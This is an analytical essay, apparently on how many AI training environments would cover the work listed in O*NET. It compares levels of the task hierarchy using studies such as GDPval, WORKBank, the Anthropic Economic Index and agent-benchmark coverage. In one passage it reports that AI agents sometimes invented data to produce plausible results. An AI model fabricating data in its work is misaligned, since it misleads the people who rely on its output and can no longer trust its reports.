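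Difficulty also varies within a statement, but this matters less for the count. The graded tasks in GDPval would take a professional between 15 minutes and 605 hours, with a median of four hours. The models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested in 2025 did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. GPT-5's performance also fell when the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to format the result. As with Calendar Gym, a builder can vary difficulty in these ways by writing different graded tasks for the same environment. Different software or a different kind of data usually requires building something new, which a count of statements doesn't capture.

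### How many statements GDPval reaches

GDPval is one test of how many O*NET task statements a large set of graded tasks can cover. Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations with the highest total wages whose work is mostly digital. They had GPT-4o label every task statement as digital or not, then weighted each statement by the average of its relevance, importance and frequency ratings. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of the weighted total was digital. This gave 44 occupations, from software developers to concierges.

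Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the graded tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product an expert made in response. The professionals matched their requests to the O*NET statements for their occupation. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, partly to check that it was representative of the occupation. The full set has 1,320 graded tasks, 30 per occupation.

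OpenAI has released 220 GDPval tasks, five for each of 44 occupations. They cover 208 of the 1,470 task statements for those occupations, about 14%. The average occupation has 33 statements, and its five GDPval tasks cover between four and five of them. Some of the remaining statements describe physical work, which GDPval deliberately excludes. Even if only 60% of the statements were digital, the tasks would cover at most about 24% of the digital ones.

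The same 220 graded tasks cover 26 of the 41 generalized work activities, or 63%, so their coverage looks more than four times as high at the broadest level as at the finest. Patwardhan and colleagues designed the full set to cover a majority of each occupation's work activities, which is far easier than covering a majority of its task statements.

A graded task can match a task statement without testing much of the work the statement describes. The conference poster for *GDPval* includes a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, who has to write a manual for booking new and prospective members into the club's guest houses, using one document that lists the steps and another with screenshots. Taking reservations is ordinary work for a concierge, but a model can produce a good manual by turning notes into a well-formatted PDF, without making a booking. To practise booking, it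 would need a replica of the reservation system and guests who change their plans. GDPval excludes work that depends on proprietary software or on communication between people, so it leaves out much of what makes an environment expensive to build.

Most graded tasks in GDPval also involve more than one statement. If just over half of the 220 released tasks do, there are at least 331 matches to only 208 statements, so some statements come up repeatedly while most never do. Evidently, professionals who draw on their own work don't cover O*NET's list evenly, and a vendor who hires them to write graded tasks should expect the same pattern. To cover every statement, the vendor would have to commission tasks for the neglected ones individually.

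### Filtering the list

An analyst can reduce the total as much by filtering statements as by moving to a higher level. For WORKBank, Shao and colleagues began with 18,796 statements from 923 occupations and kept those that met four conditions:

- GPT-4o judged that the occupation mainly involves using computers.
- GPT-4o judged that someone could finish the task on a computer.
- O*NET classified the statement as core or supplemental.
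- Workers perform the task more than monthly.

Only 2,131 statements (about one in nine) remained, from 287 occupations. There are almost as many detailed work activities (DWAs), 2,087, but this is a coincidence. The 2,131 statements describe frequent computer work in under a third of O*NET's occupations, and may include duplicates, while the DWAs cover the whole economy, including work such as repairing engines. Two people who each estimate that the economy needs about 2,100 environments could therefore disagree about almost everything those environments should contain.

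WORKBank's filter is much stricter than the physical gate in the RL Feasibility Index, which more than half of all statements pass. One reason is that GPT-4o first classified whole occupations. A microbiologist who spends most of the day at a laboratory bench also writes reports on a computer. If GPT-4o classifies microbiologists as not mainly using computers, the filter removes all of their statements, including those about writing reports. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink judged each statement separately, so they could keep statements about computer work in such occupations.

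The frequency condition removes more. It makes sense for a survey in which workers have to remember how they do a task, but less sense for a list of environments. The people who prepare an annual budget or close a year's accounts may do so only once a year, but companies pay well for this computer work, and a model meant to replace an accountant would have to learn it.

Shao and colleagues kept only occupations with at least ten respondents, so they reported results for 844 statements from 104 occupations. This last reduction reflects whom they could recruit, so 844 does not measure how many tasks AI agents could perform or how many environments would cover them.

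### Matching real work to statements

To find out which tasks people already use AI for, or which environments to build first, researchers have to match records of real work to the list of task statements. For the first Anthropic Economic Index paper, Handa and colleagues matched a million Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the list. Their version had 19,530 statements, too many to fit into a model's prompt, so they built a tree that the model could search from the top down.

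First, they converted each statement into a vector of 768 numbers, so that statements with similar meanings were close together. A clustering algorithm then grouped the statements into neighbourhoods of about 40. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposed broader categories, looking also at the nearest statements outside it. Claude then removed duplicate categories, assigned every statement to the best-fitting one, and renamed each category to suit its final contents. The finished tree had 12 categories at the top, 474 in the middle and the 19,530 statements at the bottom.

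The middle level has 474 categories, compared with O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities and 2,087 DWAs. Handa and colleagues set the approximate size of each level in advance so that the number of entries would shrink by the same factor at every step. With 12 categories at the top and 19,530 statements at the bottom, this rule gives a middle level of about 484. The number of categories therefore comes from the rule and is not evidence of how many kinds of work there are or how many environments they need.

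A smaller model first judged whether each conversation was relevant to any occupation. Claude then chose a top-level category, a middle-level category within it, and finally one task statement. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three statements per conversation and got similar results. They reported only statements with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, to protect privacy and reduce noise. By this measure, about 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three quarters.

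A search of this kind can't recover from a wrong choice at the top. It also has trouble with near-duplicates. If Claude assigns every conversation about staffing forecasts to the human resources managers' statement, the near-identical one for compensation managers will appear unused. Allowing three matches per conversation would only partly solve this, since a common duty can have more than three versions. Some of the unused statements may therefore describe work that people already do with Claude. A statement can also appear used when nobody in that occupation asked, because matches don't identify the user's occupation. As Handa and colleagues point out, a question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own meals.

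In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers about how they use AI in their jobs. They conclude that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. If so, a lab that used such logs to set priorities would favour vaguely worded statements, for which a single environment is least likely to be enough.

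In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) still matches conversations to tasks and occupations, but it now also sorts them by what Claude produced, which O*NET doesn't record. It uses more than 30 types of output. Among work conversations, 20% produced documents and reports, 9% explanations and 7% email drafts. Like an application replica, a type of output can belong to any number of occupations. It also gives a builder some of the information that a task statement often lacks, since a grader for a database query has to check different things from a grader for a marketing plan.

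## One environment for each detailed work activity

Building one environment for each detailed work activity (DWA) gives 2,087 environments, about a ninth of the number of task statements. The main argument for this level is that DWAs merge duplicate duties that a comparison of wording would miss, such as the two personnel forecasts. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that only 2.26% of distinct task statements appear word for word under more than one occupation, so merging identical wording would barely change the count.

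Many DWAs are still specific enough to indicate a product a grader could score. "Calculate tax information" should produce a figure, "Prepare tests" an exam, and "Write grant proposals" a proposal. But "Serve on institutional or departmental committees", which Singulariki lists for 58 occupations, doesn't specify a product, so the environment's builder would have to decide what counts as doing it well.

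### Two studies that rated DWAs

Researchers who study AI and jobs have occasionally used DWAs. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) review 19 studies in depth in _Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_, and only two of those studies collected their own ratings of DWAs.

In the earlier one, *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) studied which work suited machine learning as it then existed, mostly programs that learned from examples to turn an input into an output. Their rubric has 23 statements about a piece of work. Raters from the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower marked each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten people scored each DWA, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. One criterion was whether actions and their results can be measured well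 enough for a machine to learn the connection, which is close to asking whether a grader is possible.

The 2,069 DWAs averaged 3.47 out of 5, and the middle half scored between 3.25 and 3.70. Occupation scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.11 compared with 0.32 for DWAs, because most jobs combine suitable and unsuitable activities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning would affect most occupations but fully automate few if any, and that employers would have to redesign jobs to benefit from it.

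The scores can't show whether the statements under a DWA belong together. Raters scored only DWAs, and each statement's score was derived from those, so two statements linked only to the same DWA always have the same score. The rubric is also out of date. It treats extensive physical activity as an obstacle, but it was written before language models could program or operate software, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that it would need updating.

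Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated both DWAs and task statements by whether a language model could halve the time the work takes without lowering its quality. The possible labels were no exposure, direct exposure (the model alone is enough), and exposure with additional software. The authors labelled the clearly physical DWAs themselves, and contractors with experience reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the rest of the 2,087. GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 task statements, together with their occupations.

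Eloundou and colleagues could not rely on DWA labels alone, because some task statements in the O*NET release they used had no DWA. One was about kindergarten teachers involving parent volunteers in activities. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) reports that O*NET has since completed the links. Some DWAs also covered very different work. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" includes casino cashiers who cash patrons' checks, which involves handling money in person, and online merchants who email order confirmations, which takes only a computer. Most of the human raters didn't know which occupations a DWA belonged to, so they couldn't account for such differences. Eloundou and colleagues therefore had people label some statements directly, including those without a DWA and those for which the DWA labels gave no clear answer.

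They then compared the human labels with GPT-4's, and GPT-4's labels with those it gave under a slightly different prompt.

| What counts as exposure | Human and GPT-4: agreement | Correlation | GPT-4 with two prompts: agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 80.8% | 0.22 | 91.1% | 0.61 |
| Direct, plus exposure with software at half weight | 65.6% | 0.59 | 76.0% | 0.71 |
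| Both at full weight | 82.1% | 0.65 | 82.4% | 0.68 |

The 80.8% agreement in the first row is not far above chance. People labelled about 15% of statements as directly exposed and GPT-4 about 14%. Two raters who applied the label at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time (0.85 × 0.86 + 0.15 × 0.14), which is why the correlation is only 0.22.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of using DWAs. The human labels came mostly from DWAs and GPT-4's came from statements, so both the rater and the level differ. In the middle row, where only the prompt changed, GPT-4's labels differed on 24% of statements. To measure how well the two levels agree, the same rater would have to label both with the same rubric.

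Later work found that exposure scores depend heavily on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models apply the 2023 rubric. The models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. All three rated the same statements, so the choice of O*NET level caused none of this disagreement.

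Researchers still differ on which level to rate. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had an ensemble of language models rate DWAs, with commercial risks such as legal liability as a second factor. Mouchel and colleagues went back to rating task statements and gave seven models the DWA only as context. Their labels differ from those of 2023 mostly on work that would need additional software. They argue that how much this work should count is a choice that data can't settle. For someone counting environments, though, the question is practical, because a model can practise this work only if somebody builds or copies the software.

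### Testing "Estimate labor requirements"

Comparing what a DWA's task statements would need from an environment tests the DWA more directly. The table does this for the five statements under "Estimate labor requirements", based on a plausible reading of their wording.

| Duty | Software | Starting data | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel forecast by a human resources manager | Staff database, spreadsheet | Current staff, turnover, growth plans | Staff needed by department and year |
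| Personnel forecast by a compensation and benefits manager | The same | The same | The same |
| Workers for construction sites | Scheduling program, spreadsheet | Building schedule, available workers by trade | The right trades on site on the right days |
| Staff and equipment for moving or storing materials | Warehouse system, spreadsheet | Expected deliveries, handling speeds, machines | All deliveries handled on time at a reasonable cost |
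| Staffing and facilities for a preschool | Word processor, spreadsheet | Expected enrolment, rooms, staffing rules | Enough staff and space in every session, and suitable programme descriptions |

Five statements make ten pairs. The two personnel forecasts match in every column, so one environment would serve both.

Each forecast could use the same spreadsheet as the construction duty, but would need a different grader. A personnel forecast can be good if its yearly totals are right, while a construction plan with the right total can still fail because the electricians arrive before the walls are up. The warehouse duty also needs a different grader, one that accepts several combinations of staff and equipment instead of comparing one number with a reference answer, because a warehouse might manage with fewer people if it had more forklifts. The preschool duty includes writing descriptions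 of the programmes, so its grader would also need a rubric for the text as well as a check on the staffing.

That leaves three pairs. The construction and warehouse duties are the most alike, because for both a simulation could test whether the planned workforce finishes on time. But the construction simulation would have to model the order in which trades work, while the warehouse simulation would have to model the flow of goods. The preschool duty has little in common with either beyond the spreadsheet.

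If statements can share an environment only when their software, data and grader all match, this DWA needs four environments for its five statements. A builder could instead put all the files and programs into one simulated office, write four graders, and might call the result a single environment. Exposure ratings don't show these differences. On Singulariki's page for the DWA, all five statements have the same label from Eloundou and colleagues' study, exposure with additional software.

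### When one environment is enough

A reasonable criterion is that a DWA fits one environment only if its task statements share tools and a standard of success. Two statements share tools if the same application replicas let a model do both. They share a standard of success if one grader would correctly score attempts at both with only the reference answer or case details changed. The two personnel forecasts meet this criterion, but "Estimate labor requirements" as a whole does not.

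The criterion leaves out starting data because a builder can load new files into an existing replica. This is cheap for a price list but expensive for several years of a company's correspondence, so a count based on the criterion can understate the cost of building.

A single environment could probably cover most of "Order materials, supplies, or equipment", even though this DWA is among the widest. It has 75 statements from 70 occupations on Singulariki's list, 14 times as many occupations as "Estimate labor requirements". A restaurant, a laboratory and a workshop buy different things, but in each case someone has to find the right items, choose quantities and a supplier, and place an order. One replica of a purchasing system could hold all three catalogues, and one grader could check the order against the stated needs, the budget and the delivery date. Some occupations would need something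 extra, for instance where choosing the item takes technical knowledge or the buyer has to negotiate by phone.

Other wide DWAs fit a single environment less well. "Evaluate student work" has 115 task statements from 55 occupations. Teachers of physics and of painting might record marks in the same software, but a grader that can tell whether someone has marked a physics problem correctly can't judge comments on a painting. For "Record operational or production data", the widest DWA with 87 occupations, one set of tools may not suit every occupation. Typing figures into a form is easy to simulate, but some workers first have to read them from a gauge or inspect a product.

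The number of occupations is therefore a poor guide to the number of environments. A better guide is whether the product has much the same form wherever people make it, as a purchase order does.

### Measures of variety within a DWA

*The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026), the most detailed study of what DWAs contain, splits them into small steps. For each DWA, four language models each drafted a list of steps, read the other drafts and voted. Stronger models settled contested cases, and Gao and Huang discarded 126 DWAs on which agreement remained low. The other 1,961 yielded 15,817 steps, with 5 to 13 per DWA and an average of about eight.

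They then grouped the steps by the meaning of their descriptions into seven classes, such as diagnosis, planning and physical work with tools. In 96 DWAs, about 5%, the steps were spread too evenly across the classes for any one to dominate. More than a third of all steps, such as reviewing or documenting something, were too generic to belong to a class.

These figures describe variety among the steps of an activity, not among its task statements. A DWA with eight steps doesn't need eight environments, since a model normally takes many steps in a single graded task. The models also generated the lists of steps without observations of people doing the work, and humans checked a later classification of 150 steps but not the lists.

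One of Gao and Huang's results shows that grouping work by its wording can hide large differences. Their class for diagnosis included steps with verbs such as "inspect", "examine" and "review". When they divided it more finely, the average score for potential automation ranged from 0.03 in a group about monitoring physical equipment to 0.60 in a group about analysing data. DWA titles use the same kinds of verbs, so two activities that sound alike may need different tools.

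Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's data could support a better measure. They had three language models rate each pairing of a task statement with one of its DWAs for cognitive difficulty, physical requirements and regulation, on scales from 0 to 4. A physical rating of 0 means someone can do the work entirely on a computer. Grouping these ratings by DWA would show how many DWAs mix computer work with physical work, like the one for casino cashiers and online merchants. It would not show whether the computer tasks in a DWA share software or a grader, which nobody seems to have measured across O*NET.

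### Statements with several DWAs

Statements with more than one DWA affect how many graded tasks a builder writes and which DWAs seem most important, but they don't add environments, because there is one environment per DWA. A builder who wrote ten graded tasks for each statement under each of its DWAs would write 240,870 for release 31.0, compared with 188,380 if each statement counted once.

Whether the extra environments are wasted depends on the task statement. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give the example "diagnose and repair heating systems". The diagnosis takes judgement but no physical contact, while the repair takes less thought but must be done by hand. Separating them helps, because a software environment could cover the diagnosis and leave out the repair. By contrast, Eloundou and colleagues include a statement for acute care nurses about setting up, operating or monitoring equipment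 such as ventilators, which has one DWA for operating medical instruments and another for preparing equipment. If a different builder took each DWA and read the whole statement, both could simulate the same ventilator.

The same problem arises when a lab ranks DWAs by how much time workers spend on them. If a duty takes ten hours a week and has two DWAs, adding its full time to both counts ten hours as twenty. Splitting the time equally keeps the total right, but it assumes both parts take equally long, which is unlikely for a quick diagnosis and a long repair.

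### Work that chains several DWAs

Even if every DWA fitted one environment, separate environments would leave out the connections between activities. A construction manager may estimate how many workers a project needs, work out what they will cost, and assign them to shifts. O*NET has a DWA for each of these. In separate environments, the model would start the cost estimate with a correct number of workers and the shift plan with an approved budget. On the job, it would start both tasks with its own earlier results, including any mistakes.

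Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time in each of the three environments. If every step has to be right and the errors are independent, it completes the whole job about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The real figure could be lower if the model has never had to work from its own imperfect results. It could be higher because a later step can expose an earlier mistake. For example, a manager who finds that the cost is far above the budget might recheck the number of workers. But separate environments give a model no practice in going back to correct earlier steps, and their graders don't reward it for doing so.

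Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks depend on the completion of others, and that their results would largely fail if task lists misrepresent how people work. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) criticize task lists more strongly, arguing that they leave out workflow, relationships and knowledge that people can't fully put into words. They also point out that the newer models in Yin and colleagues' study disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix physical and cognitive work. That fits their argument, since supervisors spend much of their time coordinating other people's work, but it doesn't prove that missing connections between tasks caused the disagreement.

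Some builders simulate a whole workplace instead of building an environment for each activity. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe startups that equip a virtual machine with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser, so that a model can train for an entire office job. One workplace could include dozens of detailed work activities, and the same activity could appear in many workplaces. The number of environments would then depend on how many kinds of workplace a lab wanted to cover, and each would cost more than an environment for a single activity.

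The list of DWAs doesn't help much in designing these workplaces. O*NET's task statements show which activities belong to the same occupation, but not the order in which people do them or what they carry over from one activity to the next. A builder has to learn that from people who do the job, as Plato does.

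## Intermediate and generalized work activities as units

One environment per entry would mean 332 environments for the intermediate work activities (IWAs) or 41 for the generalized work activities (GWAs). But most entries at both levels include work with different software and different standards of success, so it makes more sense to treat each entry as a portfolio, a group of environments that give a model varied practice in one broad activity. Estimating the total number of environments then requires knowing how many each portfolio needs, which O*NET doesn't record.

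### From labor requirements to decision-making

The five task statements under "Estimate labor requirements" seemed to need four environments. The intermediate work activity above it, "Determine resource needs of projects or operations", also covers materials, equipment and information technology. On Singulariki's page for it, architectural drafters, medical equipment repairers, tile setters and network administrators all have more than one task statement. The environments for a tile setter and a network administrator would have hardly anything in common. A tile setter might work out the number of tiles from the dimensions of a room, which a grader could check with simple arithmetic. A network administrator might plan new servers from records of past traffic, and the grader would have to simulate the load to check that the servers could handle it.

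One level further up, the generalized work activity Making Decisions and Solving Problems has 11 intermediate work activities. For each one, the table gives the number of occupations, taken from Singulariki's *Making Decisions and Solving Problems*, and a guess at what a grader would check.

| IWA | Occupations | What a grader might check |
|---|---|---|
| Select materials or equipment for operations or projects | 142 | The items suit the job |
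| Determine resource needs of projects or operations | 77 | The planned resources are enough |
| Determine operational methods or procedures | 70 | The method works and is safe |
| Determine values or prices of goods or services | 58 | The estimate is close to a known price |
| Implement procedures or processes | 55 | The model followed every step |
| Diagnose health conditions or disorders | 33 | The diagnosis matches the confirmed one |
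| Diagnose system or equipment problems | 27 | The model found the real fault |
| Authorize business activities or transactions | 23 | The approval follows company rules |
| Edit written materials or documents | 20 | The text is accurate and reads well |
| Alter audio or video recordings | 8 | The recording matches the brief |
| Make legal decisions | 3 | The ruling follows from the law and the facts |

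The occupation counts add up to 516, so at most 516 occupations have a task statement under the decision-making GWA. O*NET has importance ratings for this GWA in 894 occupations, averaging 3.99 out of 5, so at least 378 occupations have a rating but no task statement. Hand grinding and polishing workers have an average rating of 4.80, the same as general pediatricians. Both may well make important decisions all day, but a builder can't tell from the rating what to simulate.

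The examples in O*NET's questionnaires also show that a single GWA covers a wide range of work. For coordinating other people's work, O*NET's low-level example is exchanging information at a shift change, and its high-level example is acting as general contractor for a large industrial complex. For inspecting equipment, structures or materials, the examples in O*NET's *Appendix G OE Work Activities Questionnaire Sept 2021* (2021) range from checking that a building's doors are locked to thoroughly inspecting an aircraft engine.

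Broad headings can also separate similar work, such as estimating labor and estimating its cost. The DWA in Singulariki's *Estimate time requirements for development or production projects* belongs to the same IWA as the labor estimates. The DWA in Singulariki's *Estimate time or monetary resources needed to complete projects* belongs to a different IWA and a different GWA. Someone estimating how long a project will take could be doing either. A lab that built one portfolio per GWA would pay twice for environments that cover this kind of work, and would still have to put medical diagnosis and audio editing in the same portfolio.

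The entries also differ greatly in size. In O*NET's official list, every GWA has at least one IWA and five have exactly one, but Handling and Moving Objects has 47, including "Sew garments or materials" and "Embalm corpses". A single environment might be enough for some narrow IWAs. For example, one calendar replica could cover much of "Schedule appointments", but "Develop educational programs, plans, or procedures" would need far more environments.

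### The case for a few hundred portfolios

The best argument for these levels is that models may learn general skills. Estimating staff for a building site and for a warehouse both involve finding the constraints in a set of documents, calculating what the work requires, and checking that the plan meets the deadline. A model that had practised this in several trades might be able to do it in a new trade without an environment for that trade. The number of environments needed would then depend on the number of distinct skills rather than the number of duties. GWAs are better suited to representing general skills than to listing duties, because their developers defined them as behaviours that many tasks share. If the argument is right, 332 portfolios could be more than enough.

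The way AI agents work gives some support to using these broader activities as units. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent setups on 16 tasks. The agents wrote programs to solve essentially all of the tasks, including visual design, for which people mostly used graphical applications. A model that works mainly through code has less need to practise with every application people use, so differences in software might matter less than a comparison of human jobs suggests.

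But the agents' work was worse than the humans', and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. Some of these agents ran on GPT-4o, and newer models are much stronger, but the result still shows that a shared way of working doesn't guarantee that a model will meet each occupation's standards. The number of environments needed depends on transfer, which only training experiments can measure. Even if transfer is strong, a portfolio would need several environments, because a model trained in only one may learn that environment's quirks instead of the general skill.

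### What people used Copilot for

IWAs have proved useful for describing what people do with AI. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used them to classify conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot. They chose IWAs because they are fairly specific but still apply across occupations. Matching conversations to task statements, as Handa and colleagues did for Claude, makes it harder to identify abilities that many occupations could use.

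Their data came from conversations in the United States between January and September 2024. One sample contained about 100,000 random conversations, and another contained about 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For each conversation, GPT-4o separately summarised the user's goal and what the chatbot did, phrasing both like IWA titles. The researchers ranked all 332 IWAs by how close they were in meaning to these summaries, and GPT-4o then judged, in batches of 20 down the ranked list, whether each IWA applied. The average conversation matched about three IWAs for the user's goal and six for the chatbot's actions. In 40% of conversations, the two sets had no IWA in common. For example, when someone is trying to fix a printer, the user's activity is operating equipment and the chatbot's is explaining how to use it.

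The main result was that people used Copilot most often, and most successfully, for information work (creating, processing and communicating information). It did worse at data analysis and at generating images. In the last month, 28 IWAs, about 8% of the list, accounted for 75% of user goals, up from 20 in the first month. As Tomlinson and colleagues point out, models have improved dramatically since 2024, and agents can now do work that a chatbot then could only discuss, so the results are a poor guide to which activities AI cannot do today.

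The study also shows that IWAs are hard to tell apart. Two people who classified the same conversations agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.51, and people and GPT-4o agreed less, at about 0.40. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) Raw agreement was well over 90%, but mainly because very few of the 332 labels apply to any one conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the moderate scores to unclear boundaries between IWAs. O*NET's list has several pairs that would be easy to confuse, such as "Develop business or marketing plans" and "Develop financial or business plans".

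To score how applicable AI is to an occupation, they added up results for the occupation's IWAs. For user goals, the score of occupation i is

aᵢ = Σⱼ 1[fⱼ ≥ 0.0005] × cⱼ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ.

Here fⱼ is the share of Copilot activity that falls under IWA j, and the bracket equals 1 if that share is at least 0.05% and 0 otherwise. The completion rate cⱼ is the proportion of conversations in which the chatbot finished what the user asked for. The scope sⱼ is the proportion in which it showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the whole activity. The weight wᵢⱼ reflects how important IWA j is to occupation i.

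Only the weight depends on the occupation. A tile setter and a network administrator therefore get the same completion rate and scope for "Determine resource needs of projects or operations", however different their estimates are. This simplification is reasonable for comparing occupations, but it ignores the differences that matter to someone building environments. Because many IWAs mix physical and non-physical tasks, the researchers reduced the weights for the chatbot's own actions to exclude the physical tasks.

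In the Copilot figures on Singulariki's page, determining resource needs had a completion rate of 92.9% but a scope of only 23.5%. Copilot usually finished what people asked, but they often asked for only a small part of the activity. Environments can have the same weakness, because a model could pass every graded task in a collection and have practised only a fraction of the work under the heading.

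### Where agent benchmarks cluster

A lab could use the same headings to find what a collection of graded tasks leaves out. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did this for 43 AI agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. Because many tasks in a benchmark resemble each other, they drew tasks in batches of five until new ones added little variety, which left 10,288. GPT-5 then matched each task to every relevant branch of two hierarchies. One consists of 23 job families and their occupations, and the other has the 41 GWAs, which the researchers call skills, at its lowest level. In a check of 90 examples, human annotators and the model agreed on about 90% of the matches.

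Together the benchmarks covered 85.4% of the skills (35 of 41) but only 56.5% of the job families (13 of 23). Breadth varied widely between individual benchmarks and had little relation to their size. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families reached (of 23) | GWAs reached (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
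| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 7 | 23 |
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |

WebShop's tasks are all about online shopping, and SWE-bench's are about fixing problems in code repositories. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, with websites for sharing files, communicating and managing projects. Its 175 tasks give practice in 23 GWAs, more than half of the total. Environments therefore don't match GWAs one to one, and a single GWA can also need many environments.

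Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management had only 1.4% of the tasks, although 88% of its work is digital. Legal work had 0.3% and is 70% digital, while architecture and engineering had 0.7% and is 71% digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour work that is easy to specify and verify. That would also affect training environments, since they need graders too. However, the study covers published benchmarks, and AI labs' private collections may be more balanced.

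Among the GWAs, the tasks cluster in Getting Information and Working with Computers, while few fall in the group of activities called Interacting with Others. The researchers note that the two popular GWAs account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, after weighting each occupation by how important the activity is to it. Neither share is unusually small, because employment is divided among 41 activities and the average share is 2.4%. The imbalance comes from the large number of tasks in these two GWAs.

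A GWA counts toward the 85.4% figure if even one task matches it, so the figure is easy to misread. A short dialogue about a shift change could count for coordinating other people's work, even if no task in the collection involved managing a construction project. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish relevant tasks, which belong under a heading, from representative tasks, which must also have the realistic scope, context and complexity of the work. By their measure, 27.0% of tasks require just one skill, whereas real work usually combines several.

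### A list of 18 activities for describing benchmarks

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, decided they needed a new list of activities to describe what a benchmark score is evidence of. Labels such as "healthcare" or "legal" are too broad, because a high score may come from a few activities within the field. Labels such as "summarization" or "retrieval" are too narrow, because finding a document is only one part of an investigation. The researchers found no existing inventory of activities across occupations that served this purpose. O*NET's GWAs apply across occupations, but they include physical activities such as moving objects and operating vehicles.

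Hua and colleagues started with O*NET's task statements for occupations that require at least a moderate amount of preparation. They removed statements that were mainly about manual work, performance or routine clerical work, which left 12,464. A stricter filter reduced these to 8,372, and a language model reworded each one to remove references to the profession. An algorithm then grouped the reworded statements by meaning into 108 clusters, and a panel of experts worked with a language model to combine the clusters into broader activities. The researchers applied the resulting labels to all 12,464 statements.

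The panel rejected lists of 38, 39 and 16 activities before accepting one of 18. The final number therefore reflects what the experts found clear and useful, and a different panel might have chosen 25. The activities also differ in size. Analysis has 1,732 statements and administration has 1,517, whereas rule enforcement has 30.

To test whether the list made sense outside O*NET, they had a language model sort 5,826 entries from ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations. It placed 98.3% of them under one of the 18 activities, but the proportions differed from O*NET's. Advising made up 3.2% of O*NET's statements and 8.9% of ESCO's entries, while troubleshooting made up 7.2% and 2.1%. The same headings can therefore describe both sources, but the number of entries under each heading depends on how the source divides up work. Someone who used those numbers to decide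 how many environments to build would get a different plan from each source.

Hua and colleagues ask for a benchmark to be described by its setting and product as well as its activity label. The setting includes the materials, the tools, the model's role and the stage of the workflow, and the product is what the grader scores. In one GDPval task, for example, the model has to produce a tool for assessing the risks of applicants for federal grants. They class this task mainly as inspection and design. A good score is evidence that the model can produce this kind of document from a fixed request, but not that it can administer grants, since nobody uses the document to review an application. An environment's builder also has to create the setting and the product. A list of activities can show that a collection lacks inspection, but choosing the materials, tools and grader still takes knowledge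 of a particular job.

### What "71.9% of daily tasks" counts

Wang and colleagues estimate that the 16 tasks in their comparison of humans and agents are representative of 287 occupations that use computers and 71.9% of their daily work activities. This estimate is too narrow to show that 16 tasks could stand in for that much work in training. If they could, even 332 portfolios would be far too many.

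They began with the 2,131 task statements that pass WORKBank's filter for frequent computer work. They labelled the skills each statement requires and chose five that seemed feasible to automate: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. These skills are involved in 71.9% of the statements, or about 1,530 if each statement counts equally. That is roughly 8% of the 18,796 statements in the O*NET release they used. Because the percentage describes the skills rather than the tasks, it would be the same whether they had written 16 tasks or 160.

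They then wrote or adapted a few tasks for each skill. For data analysis these include predicting stock prices and checking attendance records, and for design they include a company's web page and a project logo. Separately, the researchers measured how well the tasks represent each skill. For every occupation that uses a skill, they judged whether the tasks represented its requirements, then added up the employment of the occupations that passed. The result ranged from 70.1% to 95.2%, depending on the skill.

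A small sample was sensible for the study's purpose. Three people and four agents did every task in it, and recording their work and comparing it step by step would have been far too expensive for thousands of tasks. If the sample is typical, the findings about how agents work should apply to similar tasks.

A collection represents a category of work if it contains typical examples. Training requires coverage, and a collection covers a category only if a model trained on it can also do the rest of the category's work. An exam with 16 questions can show who has learned a course, but someone who studied only those 16 answers would not know the course. Checking attendance records is a fair example of data analysis, but practicing it may do little to help a model judge whether a company can repay a loan, as a credit analyst must. Published coverage figures, including the 85.4% of GWAs that agent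 benchmarks reach, measure only representation.

### Checking a collection for gaps

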